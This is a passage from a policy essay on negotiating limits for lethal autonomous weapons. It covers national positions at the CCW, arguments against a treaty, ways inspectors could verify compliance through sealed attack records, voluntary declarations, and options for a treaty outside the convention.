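China's position is less clear. In 2018 its diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper that year listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, need no human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to expand their own abilities beyond what people expect. In 2022 China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which it described in much the same terms, and to regulate the rest. This resembles the two-tier approach, but the ban would restrict China very little, because few armies would want a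 weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately.

China has also said it could support a binding treaty once conditions are right. It abstained in the October vote but did not block the September elements, which describe autonomous weapons much more broadly than its own list does. China may be avoiding a commitment for or against a treaty while leaving Russia and the United States to object.

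European governments are divided mainly over how binding the rules should be. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. Britain has preferred to build on existing law, and in 2023 it joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles whose prohibitions came from the current laws of war. France, Germany and Britain all want to keep working in the CCW, so they are unlikely to lead a rival process.

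### The case against a treaty

Russia and the United States are right that an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal, whether or not it uses AI, and a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But existing law sets no specific limit on how long a commander may leave an autonomous weapon switched on, or how large an area it may search. Two armies could apply the same duty to take precautions, one with a limit of ten minutes and the other with a limit of a week. States agreed to ban blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, because a specific rule is harder to dispute.

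The American point about revising the text is stronger. The CCW has produced no new protocol in 23 years, so a rule that depended on today's technology could be out of date before it took effect. The ICRC's two additions would stay relevant longer than most because they concern the target, and whether a weapon searches for people will be as clear in 2040 as it is now, even if the software is entirely different.

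Opponents also argue that a treaty rewards countries that ignore it. For example, the Japanese news site says that a treaty without Russia, North Korea and China would restrict Japan but none of these neighbours. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. The Japanese government said in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, with all the important military powers taking part.

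How much a violator gains depends on what the treaty prohibits. A ban on all autonomous weapons would leave Japan's warships exposed to missiles, which is a good reason not to propose one. A ban only on those that target people would still let Japan use autonomous weapons to sink an invasion fleet. A violator could use the banned weapons against Japanese soldiers where jamming keeps pilots from choosing each target, which could give it a real advantage in a land war. Japan would have to judge whether that advantage outweighs the benefit of keeping the weapons rare and their users isolated.

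### What inspectors could check

Inspecting weapons in storage would prove little, because an army could change the software afterwards. Attacks leave more evidence, and a treaty could require armies to preserve it.

A record of a drone attack could contain the video, the box around the target, the operator's command and the time. The army would not have to show this to anyone at first. A system of sealed records could work like this:

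1. After each attack, a program turns the record into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a different code.
2. The army sends the code to an international office the same day. Nobody can reconstruct the video from it.
3. If someone later alleges that a drone chose its own victim, the army hands over the record.
4. Inspectors compute the code again. If it matches, the army has not altered the record since the day of the attack.

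The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system like this in 2013. An army could still fake a record before sealing it, but it would have to do so convincingly without knowing which attacks anyone would later question. If investigators found a wrecked drone and the army had no record of its last attack, the missing record would itself be suspicious.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If no human chose the target in 5% of attacks, a sample of 60 honest records would have a 95% chance of including at least one such attack. If the share were only 1%, the chance would fall to 45%, and inspectors would need about 300 records to raise it to 95% again. No army is likely to permit such audits in the middle of a war, so the records would mostly help to settle individual accusations and support investigations afterwards.

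Hardware can show what a weapon is unable to do. A drone can't search for people without a camera or other suitable sensor and a processor that can run recognition software. This matters more under the September text, which depends on what a system can do, than it would under a definition based on use. The warhead also limits the possible targets, since the three grams of explosive in Russell's example would do nothing to a tank. But the hardware in a larger drone may suit both a pilot's terminal guidance and an autonomous search for soldiers.

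Test records could help inspectors check the software. The ICRC wants any treaty to keep the experts' requirements for testing in realistic and varied conditions. Inspectors could review the results, or watch a drone choose between a tank and a dummy heated to body temperature. Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data, and a test of this kind requires neither. An army could still install different software after the test. If it had registered a hash of the tested version, investigators could compare that hash with the software from a captured drone, if they could read the software, as Ukrainian specialists could with the Molniya.

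None of this would stop an army from obeying the rules for ten years and then switching its drones to an illegal mode on the first day of a war. But by the second week, the army would find the switch harder to hide. In the repeated game, shorter concealment would make restraint easier to sustain.

### Voluntary promises

Governments that dislike treaties have made several promises outside them. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. They promise, among other things, to review whether new weapons are legal, test them, train their users and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. These are sensible precautions, but the declaration does not ban any weapons or provide for inspections. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

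Voluntary texts can lose support too, as the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) show. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. These texts had no legal force and still lost the support of the two largest military powers, so their lack of legal force is a poor reason to prefer them to a treaty.

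The narrowest promise came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It required little of either government, since neither wanted software to launch missiles. Neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise, and it doesn't cover software that warns of an attack or advises on a response. Still, it was an agreement between the two main rivals on a limit to military AI, which the Geneva talks have not produced.

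Confidence-building measures are steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely without limiting the number of weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a paper on them that Brazil submitted to the experts. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 accord that kept American and Soviet warships from harassing one another. Under it, uncrewed ships might have to keep a minimum distance and signal that no one is aboard, and commanders would have a telephone line for asking whether a collision was an accident.

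These measures would help most with a flash war, which neither side intends, and much less with a drone that hunts people, because an army that sends one intends the result. The United States and China could agree on them while continuing to arm, so the measures are probably the most achievable step between the two countries.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want binding rules have three ways around Russia's veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes one of them, which stays within the convention, as an option if consensus fails. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference to negotiate it. A majority is 65 parties, and 66 had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

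That is a very thin margin, because a government can be ready to negotiate and still not want to provoke Washington by forcing a conference. Forcing one may not avoid the veto either. Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, and Russia would certainly raise this objection.

The General Assembly could instead open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Or a group of willing governments could invite others to a separate conference, as one did for landmines. Campaigners count 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, which is more than enough for either. But the 163 votes in October were for negotiations inside the CCW, and some of those countries would not support moving the negotiations elsewhere.

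A separate treaty is therefore unlikely before 2028. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait, and Britain, France and Germany would probably do so. If Russia or the United States blocks a binding protocol again in 2028, a breakaway process becomes fairly likely, because its supporters would already have a complete draft and could no longer expect much from another two years of talks.

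The first members of a breakaway treaty would mostly be states that don't build advanced autonomous weapons. They could still matter if they included countries that make components or buy drones, because manufacturers that wanted to sell to them would have to leave out the ability to hunt people. But the treaty would not directly restrain the United States, Russia or China, and probably not Ukraine while Russia stayed outside.
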